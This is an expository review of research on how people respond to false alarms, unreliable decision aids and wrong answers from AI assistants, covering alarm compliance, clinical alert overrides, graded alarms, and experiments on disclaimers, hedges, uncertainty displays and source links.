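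People who ignore an alarm because it is nearly always false may well be right about how often it is false, but ignoring it can still be a mistake. If an alarm has a 1.9% chance of being real, a $5 check finds 80% of dangers, and each danger that gets through costs $500, then checking the alarm prevents about $7.50 in losses on average, which is more than the check costs.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

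Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this field. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are real, and reliance in this narrow sense only on how often silence means safety. With the low threshold in the example, silence is wrong only about once in 19,000 cases, so people could safely do other work between alarms, no matter how many of the alarms were false.

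*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while checking whether a deliberately hard-to-read gauge was within a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an aid that was right in 60% of trials. For one group, the imperfect aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. For another, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told these students which kind of error to expect.

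Misses reduced only narrow reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, but they responded to alarms just as fast (0.37 seconds against 0.41). False alarms reduced narrow reliance and also slowed responses to alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm. They also tracked the target poorly even before any alarm had sounded, although they could have ignored the gauge until then because the aid never missed a failure.

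The false alarms may have made the students distrust the aid altogether. Another possibility is that looking at the gauge beforehand was a sensible way to prepare, because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and a student could be fairly sure that an alarm was coming and that it might well be false. Dixon and colleagues considered this second explanation but thought it fitted poorly with the students' slow responses. With about eight people in each group, the experiment could not settle the question. Eye tracking in an earlier experiment also suggested that frequent false alarms draw people's attention to the raw data and away from other tasks (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

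*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes an experiment that avoided the problem of constant interruptions. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not, and after each trial the students learned whether they had been right. Varying the green cue's accuracy did not change compliance with the red cue. But when the researchers lowered the red cue's accuracy from 95% to 75%, students stopped relying on the green cue, although it was still right 90% of the time.

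Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any sign that a system is unreliable makes them less willing to trust its silence. Another proposed explanation, that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, does not fit these results well, because both cues were visible and the students received feedback on both kinds of error. In work by Gérard and Manzey (2010), compliance fell by about 25% when the share of alarms that were real dropped from 90% to 70%. A much smaller drop in the accuracy of silence, from 98% to 93%, had the same effect on narrow reliance.

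False alarms do not always do more harm than misses. Wickens and Colcombe had 24 student pilots do a tracking task while an alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. For half of the pilots, the alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. For the other half, it made the same total number of errors but four times as many false alarms as misses. The pilots who got more false alarms tracked better and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. They responded about a second later when the tracking was easy, and the extra time may have helped them judge. The two groups took part in separate experiments, and the researchers could not fully explain the size of the difference.

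The results of the two experiments may conflict partly because the systems had different error rates. Among participants given false-alarm-prone systems, about 28% of the alarms were false for the pilots, compared with 44% for the students. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which most alarms are false.

### Responding as often as the alarm is right

James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real. If 60% are real, they respond to about 60%. Just under a tenth of participants instead responded to nearly every alarm when 75% were real and to almost none when 25% were.

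Matching is a poor strategy here too if people can't tell which alarms are real. With the low threshold in the example, a person who matched would answer 1.9% of the alarms and deal with only about two of the 100 dangers. With the high threshold, the alarm catches fewer dangers, but the person would answer 37% of the alarms and deal with about 21. So if people match their responses to an alarm's accuracy and have no way to check whether each alarm is real, an alarm that misses more dangers can leave them safer.

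People usually respond better to alarms when they can check whether they are real. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied how often alarms were real in a simulated chemical plant. When participants had only the alarm to go by, the share who responded to practically all alarms rose from 8% to 90% as the share of real alarms rose from 50% to 90%. When fewer than 40% were real, many participants ignored nearly all of them. Participants were much less likely to do this when they had access to the underlying data, even when checking it took more effort. But when their other task was made harder, they went back to ignoring alarms.

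### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software warns clinicians about prescriptions that might harm a patient, but clinicians override most of these warnings. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs.

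The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, including 98% of those for duplicate drugs. But only 2.2% were appropriate when the alert recommended a substitute because of the patient's kidney function. So clinicians were dismissing some useful alerts along with the useless ones. A high override rate alone does not show whether clinicians are carelessly dismissing every alert or filtering out the useless ones.

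The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their accuracy. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. If they were gradually learning to ignore alerts, their response to a newly introduced alert should have declined over time, but it did not. They may instead have accepted fewer reminders because they were short of time, or because patients with many reminders had more pressing problems.

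### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en-route centres were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so it is not evidence that nuisance alerts made controllers stop responding.

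Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined whether false alerts lead controllers to ignore real ones. They used radar recordings from five facilities to see what controllers did around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close together more often.

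This is the best evidence that false alarms need not produce a cry-wolf effect in skilled work. Judging by the recordings, the reason may be that controllers were already watching the radar. They often saw a conflict coming and redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded, and they could judge an alert at once from the same screen. A nurse who hears an alarm from another room, or a driver who sees a warning light, usually knows much less about whether it is real.

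But if controllers act before the alert, their behaviour is weak evidence of how far they trust it. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect, and roughly half of the alerts were real. Some controllers receive far less reliable alerts. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and classified 313 as false. Controllers there had almost no chance to learn from real alerts that responding was worthwhile.

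### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be to help people. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of ±2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

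Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, checked the estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool for predicting conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Whether a result is significant depends on how many people took part, so they measured the size of each difference instead. They also dropped several studies that had no proper comparison without the aid and added three others. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave:

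benefit of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The benefit, measured in standard deviations, reaches zero at a reliability of 65%. That is close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the benefit. One aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance on a visual search task by more than three standard deviations, although the equation predicts almost no benefit at that reliability.

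The evidence that poor aids do harm is also limited. Only two of the 12 studies, including the experiment with the 32 students, found that people did worse with an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the data would show no crossover point.

Reliability is a doubtful measure of a warning system because it counts every case where the system correctly gives no warning as a success. The low-threshold alarm in the example is right in 95% of cases, well above 70%, although 98% of its alarms are false. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the conflict tool. Its reliability was well above the crossover point when they counted all the aircraft pairs that had passed safely without an alert, but below even the lower end of the confidence interval when they counted none of them. They also tried to predict the benefit from the share of alarms that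 were real, but found no reliable relationship.

The 70% figure is therefore only a rough guide. A mediocre aid may still help someone with a hard task and nothing else to do, but it may hinder someone who could do the task well alone and has to keep dealing with the aid's errors.

### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

Designers can give an alarm several thresholds instead of one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such graded alarms in 1988. A reading above only the low threshold triggers a warning of a possible problem, and a reading above the high threshold triggers a full alarm. People can then focus on the alerts most likely to be real.

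In an experiment with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant, an alert system checked 100 containers while participants also ordered supplies. Half of the participants had a plain alarm. The others received the same number of alerts, but 52 were amber warnings and 16 were red alarms, and 14 of the red alarms were real.

| What participants could do | Plain alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
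| Repair or ignore: share repaired | About two-thirds | 31% | 99% |
| Check first: share checked | 92% | 92% | 37% |

Participants with graded alarms ordered more supplies correctly than those with a plain alarm, whether or not they could check the alerts. They also made fewer wrong repair decisions, but only when checking was impossible. When checking was possible, participants with either system checked most of the doubtful alerts and made few errors, so grading helped mainly by saving time.

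Graded alarms don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots a three-level alert and found no general benefit. In their first experiment, pilots did slightly worse on the tracking task with it than with a plain alert. Its middle level covered the aircraft that were hardest to judge, those that would pass just inside or just outside the permitted distance, so pilots still had to work those cases out themselves. Critics have objected that an alert based on distance doesn't really indicate likelihood.

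People also do not always use every level of a graded alarm. A later experiment in the simulated plant compared two kinds of graded alarm with plain alarms that had either a low or a high threshold. Participants could not check any alerts. Most of those with a four-level system ignored its lowest warning, and half responded to nearly all of its second-highest alerts, as if these were full alarms. In effect, they used it as a plain alarm with a high threshold. The actual high-threshold alarm did best. It missed more faults by itself, but participants followed it so consistently that fewer faults went unrepaired than with any other system.

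That result supports the calculation about matching, but 30% of the containers had faults. Real dangers are usually much rarer, and then even a graded alarm leaves people with a hard choice. If the alarm in the example used both its low and its high threshold, the top level would sound 158 times, and 37% of those alarms would be real. The lower level would sound 4,932 times, but only 37 of those warnings, less than 1%, would be real. At $5 a check and $500 a loss, the lower-level warnings would not be worth checking. At $5,000 a loss, they would be worth checking, even though people would have to keep checking warnings that were false more than 99% of the time.

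## What people do with wrong answers from AI assistants

A false alarm gives people something to check, but AI assistants such as ChatGPT often give wrong answers without any warning, in the same confident prose as their right ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured what people do with these wrong answers.

### How an assistant differs from a gauge

Most of the automated systems in the older experiments did one job, such as monitoring an engine. In the simulated life-support system, the researchers could list every reading a person needed to verify a diagnosis. An AI assistant answers questions about almost anything, so there is no fixed set of readings for checking its answers. The user has to decide what would count as evidence and then find it.

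*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds two differences. Assistants explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible. They also sound the same in every field, so users who don't know how to verify claims in a field have little basis for judging the advice.

A false statement can look just like a true one, so a wrong answer may lack the visible warning that a gauge gives in its red zone. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, note that people without expertise find plausible errors hard to detect unless they check the facts. They also describe clinicians who fully trusted a system's predictions about patients, although its developers knew that some were wrong. This is an anecdote about a predictive model rather than a chatbot, but the wrong predictions presumably looked like the right ones.

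Reliability also varies widely between tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on eight sets of questions. It was right 77% of the time when it judged whether robots' plans were safe, but only 8% of the time on factual questions from a test of web search. Companies also replace their models often, so what users learn about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next. Users therefore need to match their trust closely to the task and to changes in the model, which Lee and See call high functional and temporal specificity, but they get little help with either.

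### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because language models learn mostly from online text and tend to invent answers about things it rarely covers. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

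In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers showed stored wrong answers in the later experiments. Participants chose whether to see the advice in the first four experiments, but in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer.

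| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

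The percentages are shares of all six questions, so the remaining answers were wrong. In the fifth experiment, unpaid participants gave wrong answers to 38% of the questions without AI and 92% with it. Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for those without AI and 75.9 for those with it. (The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits only the paid groups, at 37.7 and 73.5.)

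Payment made people ask for advice less often, about 4.9 times instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. They also gave more right answers when they had AI. But payment raised the share of questions they declined by only about six percentage points in the fourth and fifth experiments, and hardly at all in the third. The researchers had predicted that payment would have a smaller effect on declining when AI was available, but they found no such difference.

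The paid participants would have lost nothing by declining every question. Based on the figures in the table, participants with AI in the fourth experiment lost about 36 cents on average, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Someone who believes that assistants usually get facts about films right has a good reason to answer instead of declining. That belief would have been close to correct for better models. Three that the researchers tried in July 2026 often answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments therefore show how readily people accept an answer they can't easily check, not that they ignored evidence against it.

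The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. But some of those right answers were guesses. The researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle, so an unaided participant who guessed green was marked correct.

The experiments covered only one kind of question, and the AI was almost always wrong. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the paid participants did better by checking the advice or by trusting their own guesses.

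### Wrong answers that people could have caught

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles whose answers people could check by thinking. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. For example, a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but the answer that comes to mind first is 20 cents.

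In three experiments, 1,372 people tried seven such puzzles, most of them with an optional assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

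The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answer was one that many people give without help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but the 31.5% includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the assistant. If they did as well on those puzzles as the unaided group, they were right only about 19% of the time when they consulted the assistant and it was wrong.

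People with the assistant were also more confident than people without it, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant happened to give them more wrong answers.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often, so they became better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of payment from the effect of feedback, and users of AI assistants often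 don't get such feedback.

Shaw and Nave call accepting AI answers without deliberation "cognitive surrender". They propose that AI has become a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow reasoning. However, they did not measure deliberation directly. Across their three experiments, when people consulted an assistant that was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. That would include someone who thought carefully about the assistant's explanation and found it convincing.

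Some indirect evidence suggests that deliberation mattered. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, but they rated their trust after the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant may have affected the ratings. To tell whether people skipped the reasoning or did it badly, researchers would have to question them straight after each answer, as Manzey and colleagues did in the life-support experiment.

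### Why average accuracy hides the loss

An assistant can raise people's average accuracy even if they follow most of its mistakes. With the figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where r is the share of the assistant's answers that are right:

average accuracy = r × 71.0% + (1 − r) × 31.5%

If people treat an assistant the same way however reliable it is, their average accuracy with it exceeds the unaided 45.8% once it is right more than about 36% of the time. An assistant that is right 80% of the time would raise average accuracy to about 63%, but people would still do worse than unaided on the fifth of the puzzles it got wrong.

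Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks that resemble the supervision of AI systems, such as judging whether a model was lying or whether a plan was dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and each with a short justification. A third group worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had created by dividing up the task, often with answers already filled in. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from three raters.

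| Kind of help | Questions | Correct, unaided | Correct, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved because raters with help did better on the questions the model got right. Sonnet by itself was right on 65.3% of the questions. On those, raters with its help were 7.3 points more accurate than unaided raters, and on the rest they were 16.1 points less accurate:

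overall change = 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

The gain on questions Sonnet gets right is smaller than the loss on questions it gets wrong, but it applies to nearly twice as many questions, so it almost cancels the loss. If people are answering in order to catch Sonnet's errors, though, only the loss matters. In 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Raters would correct 127 of these without its help and about 71 with it.

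Raters often missed a right answer that was on the screen. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one in a lie-detection test, and 16% did in a test of which reply people had preferred in a conversation. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its justification for that answer more convincing, or they may have been inclined to make the same mistake anyway.

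Accuracy fell most on the factual questions from the web-search test, where it was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. Unaided raters had done well on these questions, perhaps because they looked up the answers online, which the assistant could not do. The researchers do not know who used the internet, but if the unaided raters did, the suggestions may have led people to skip a check that would have worked.

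Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the differences. They collected the unaided and aided judgements in separate online studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. For the questions about dangerous plans, all the unaided judgements came from 11 people, while 43 people worked with Gemini. If those 11 were unusually careful, the help would look worse than it was. Questions were also classed as ones a model "got wrong" based on the answers it gave by itself, and raters may have seen different advice from it. Some of the difference is still probably due to the help, because the losses were large with both kinds of help and Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern when they randomised whether the assistant was right.

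### People who ignore the assistant or check it

People can also do worse by using an assistant too little. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants solved only 71.0% of the puzzles for which the assistant gave the right answer, though they could have solved them all by copying it. By that measure, they lost 29 percentage points by not consulting or not believing the assistant, about twice as much as they lost when it was wrong.

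But participants could not know in advance which answers were right, and ignoring an assistant that is wrong half the time is reasonable. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or never. Without time pressure, these participants got 51.5% of the puzzles right. More frequent users got 80.0% right when the assistant was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%.

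Older research found that people usually give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, when averaging the two opinions would be more accurate. The film experiments may have turned out differently because many participants had no opinion of their own to defend, unlike the dermatologists who mostly kept to their own judgement.

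Marai and colleagues write that researchers who design visual explanations of AI have mostly tried to increase trust, partly because they assumed people would be reluctant to use it. They now think that users' trust ranges from wary to nearly blind, so an explanation that reassures a sceptic could make another user too trusting.

Many people say they do check. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of their use. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. In their written answers, 114 people described comparing the AI's output with outside sources. One nurse checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

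These reports are only tentative evidence. The researchers had given participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, before asking whether they had done any. People's memories of checking can also be wrong, like those of the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Six of the seven researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants.

For each task, people in the survey also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, and each extra point of self-confidence with about 30% higher odds. This resembles Lee and Moray's finding that operators used automation more when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. But these associations don't show that confidence in AI makes people think less.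 People may have been more confident in the AI on easy tasks, which needed less thought.

Most people said AI reduced their mental effort, but they reported this least often for evaluating its output, in 55% of the examples where evaluation applied. People more confident in their own ability reported putting more effort into evaluation, perhaps because they knew what to look for.

Participants' reasons for not thinking critically correspond closely to the terms of the checking rule. Eighty-three people described trusting or relying on the AI, which suggests that they thought an error unlikely (low p). Fifty-eight found its answers hard to judge, often because they did not know the subject (low q). Fifty-five thought the task too trivial to matter (low L), and 44 lacked time (high c), including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota. Persuading people to trust AI less would address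 only the first reason. Another 11 did not see checking as part of their job. One of them used ChatGPT to write marketing pages and left the checking to another part of the team.

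## Which signals get the output of AI systems checked

Makers of AI assistants add signals to help people judge an answer, such as a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes, or links to its sources. Some of these signals lead people to check, but others make them more willing to accept an answer unchecked. A useful signal widens the gap between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. If both shares fall equally, people have become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

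### Disclaimers

The simplest signal is a fixed sentence that appears with every answer, right or wrong. At best it makes people read everything more carefully, and often it doesn't. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, messages about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

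A disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment that compared it with two other signals. The 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the logic questions, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

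One group saw plain advice, which named an answer and argued for it. A second group saw the advice with a reminder at the end to verify it. A third saw the advice with some words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% as it wrote them and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth saw the reasoning without the answer and had to work out what it implied. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

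| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three signals, though the reduction was borderline for the disclaimer. With highlighting or a missing answer, they also seemed to reject correct advice more often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice that people followed. But that was one of 36 comparisons, and chance alone would make about two appear significant.

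None of the signals significantly improved the ratio for the jars. People given plain advice followed 91% of the good advice and 85% of the bad, if any movement toward the advice counts as following it. Leaving out the final calculation reduced both figures, to 67% and 57%. The disclaimer may have worked better on the logic questions because people could check that advice by thinking it through. They couldn't count the chickpeas hidden in the middle of a jar, and the researchers had asked them not to use outside help.

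Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice lowered participants' scores considerably. They got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice, but would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the model had it. Their confidence didn't indicate whether they had chosen well either, because it rose more when they made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one.

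The experiment took about ten minutes, and participants saw the disclaimer only four times. Someone who uses an assistant every day will see it thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that its effect may not last.

### Hedges and admissions of ignorance

An assistant can also express doubt about a particular answer, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on that answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The overall pattern is too strong to be chance, but small differences between similar phrases mean little, because the published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses to each wording.

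In another experiment from 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well, possibly because a first-person hedge is harder to overlook.

People respond strongly to hedges, so it matters a great deal whether an assistant hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it hedged a random third of its answers, the hedged answers would be wrong no more often than the rest. People who relied on the hedges would then waste effort checking some correct answers and check some wrong ones less carefully.

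An assistant signals doubt most clearly by declining to answer. How much users can learn from this depends on how often the assistant guesses when it lacks the answer.

Suppose two assistants each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40 and declines 16, so about 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on two and declines 38, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. Only users of the second can reasonably take the fact that it answered as a sign that the answer is correct. But a low rate of wrong guesses is not enough to make an assistant useful, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

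### Scores for answers, claims and words

A long answer can contain both sound and doubtful claims, so a single hedge may not tell the user what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether more detailed signals work better. They gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions. Nearly all the participants had degrees, but none had medical jobs. Everyone saw the same prepared answers from a small OpenAI model, four right and four wrong, and could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

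A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the researchers got by prompting the model for a number. The third group saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw every word shaded by how improbable the model had rated it, and could hover over a word to see the exact figure.

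| Uncertainty display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions with a link opened | Questions with a web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Each claim | 82.0% | 51.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | No significant change | No significant change |

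No display made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaded words made them accept significantly more answers overall, whereas the highlighting in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had made people follow less advice. This may be because participants in the earlier experiment had already committed to an answer and could treat a highlighted word as a reason to keep it. Those answering the medical questions had no earlier answer to keep, and some found the shading distracting.

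Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth. A model can give a low probability to a word in a true sentence because several synonyms would fit equally well, and it can give a high probability to a false name. A reader who assumes the red words mark the doubtful facts may check the wrong part of the answer.

The scores for each claim had the largest effect on checking, but they reduced it. People opened links on far fewer questions and searched less, apparently because they used the diagram to judge the answer instead. This did little harm to accuracy here. Participants with the diagram got 64.6% of the questions right, compared with 65.7% for those with no display, who opened links much more often. The extra checks evidently seldom exposed an error, perhaps because people without medical training found the sources hard to interpret. One participant who reported verifying carefully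 and feeling very confident got only half the questions right.

Twenty-one people who had seen an uncertainty display explained why they had not checked the answer. Twelve of them had seen scores for each claim, five had seen a score for the whole answer, and four had seen shaded words. Some said they trusted the AI. Others thought the answer looked reliable and complete, and one of them felt it had "summarized all key information".

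Other participants responded to the displays as the researchers had hoped. One wrote that when the score was around 50%, "I had to really dig" to check the answer. But some did not understand where the scores came from, and some noticed that the scores did not match the quality of the answers. Villavicencio and colleagues had deliberately left the model's overconfident scores mostly uncorrected, because models in use are often overconfident too. More accurate scores might have produced better results.

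People will act on an AI system's stated certainty even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The researchers chose the claims so that the system was equally likely to be right whether its stated certainty was high or low. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

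### Explanations, links and evidence

AI assistants usually explain their answers. The explanation is an argument that the answer is right, and does not necessarily describe how the model reached it. A wrong answer therefore often comes with a fluent argument for it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant. The researchers varied whether the assistant's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made participants accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links made them accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though the increase in right ones was smaller than with explanations.

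People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the model had produced these by itself, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

The effect of links is harder to explain, because Warren and colleagues report that participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers suggest that the links may have worked mainly because they pointed to credible sources. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones. More likely, they accepted fewer wrong answers because the minority who opened the links found the errors.

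Links and explanations had some of the same side effects: with either, people were more confident in their final answer, thought the assistant had justified its answer better and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues also selected sources that contained correct information, whereas real assistants often cite pages that do not support their answers. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a cited document gives an answer authority even though the passage does not justify the conclusion. They recommend showing users the exact passage behind each claim, which would also save them from searching a long page.

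In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was much easier to reach. Each claim came with two documents that opened on the same page with one click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Convenience probably explains part of the difference from Kim and colleagues' result, but the experiment also encouraged people to read. The researchers told them that the documents were reasonably reliable, and anyone in doubt could choose "do more research", which required no further work.

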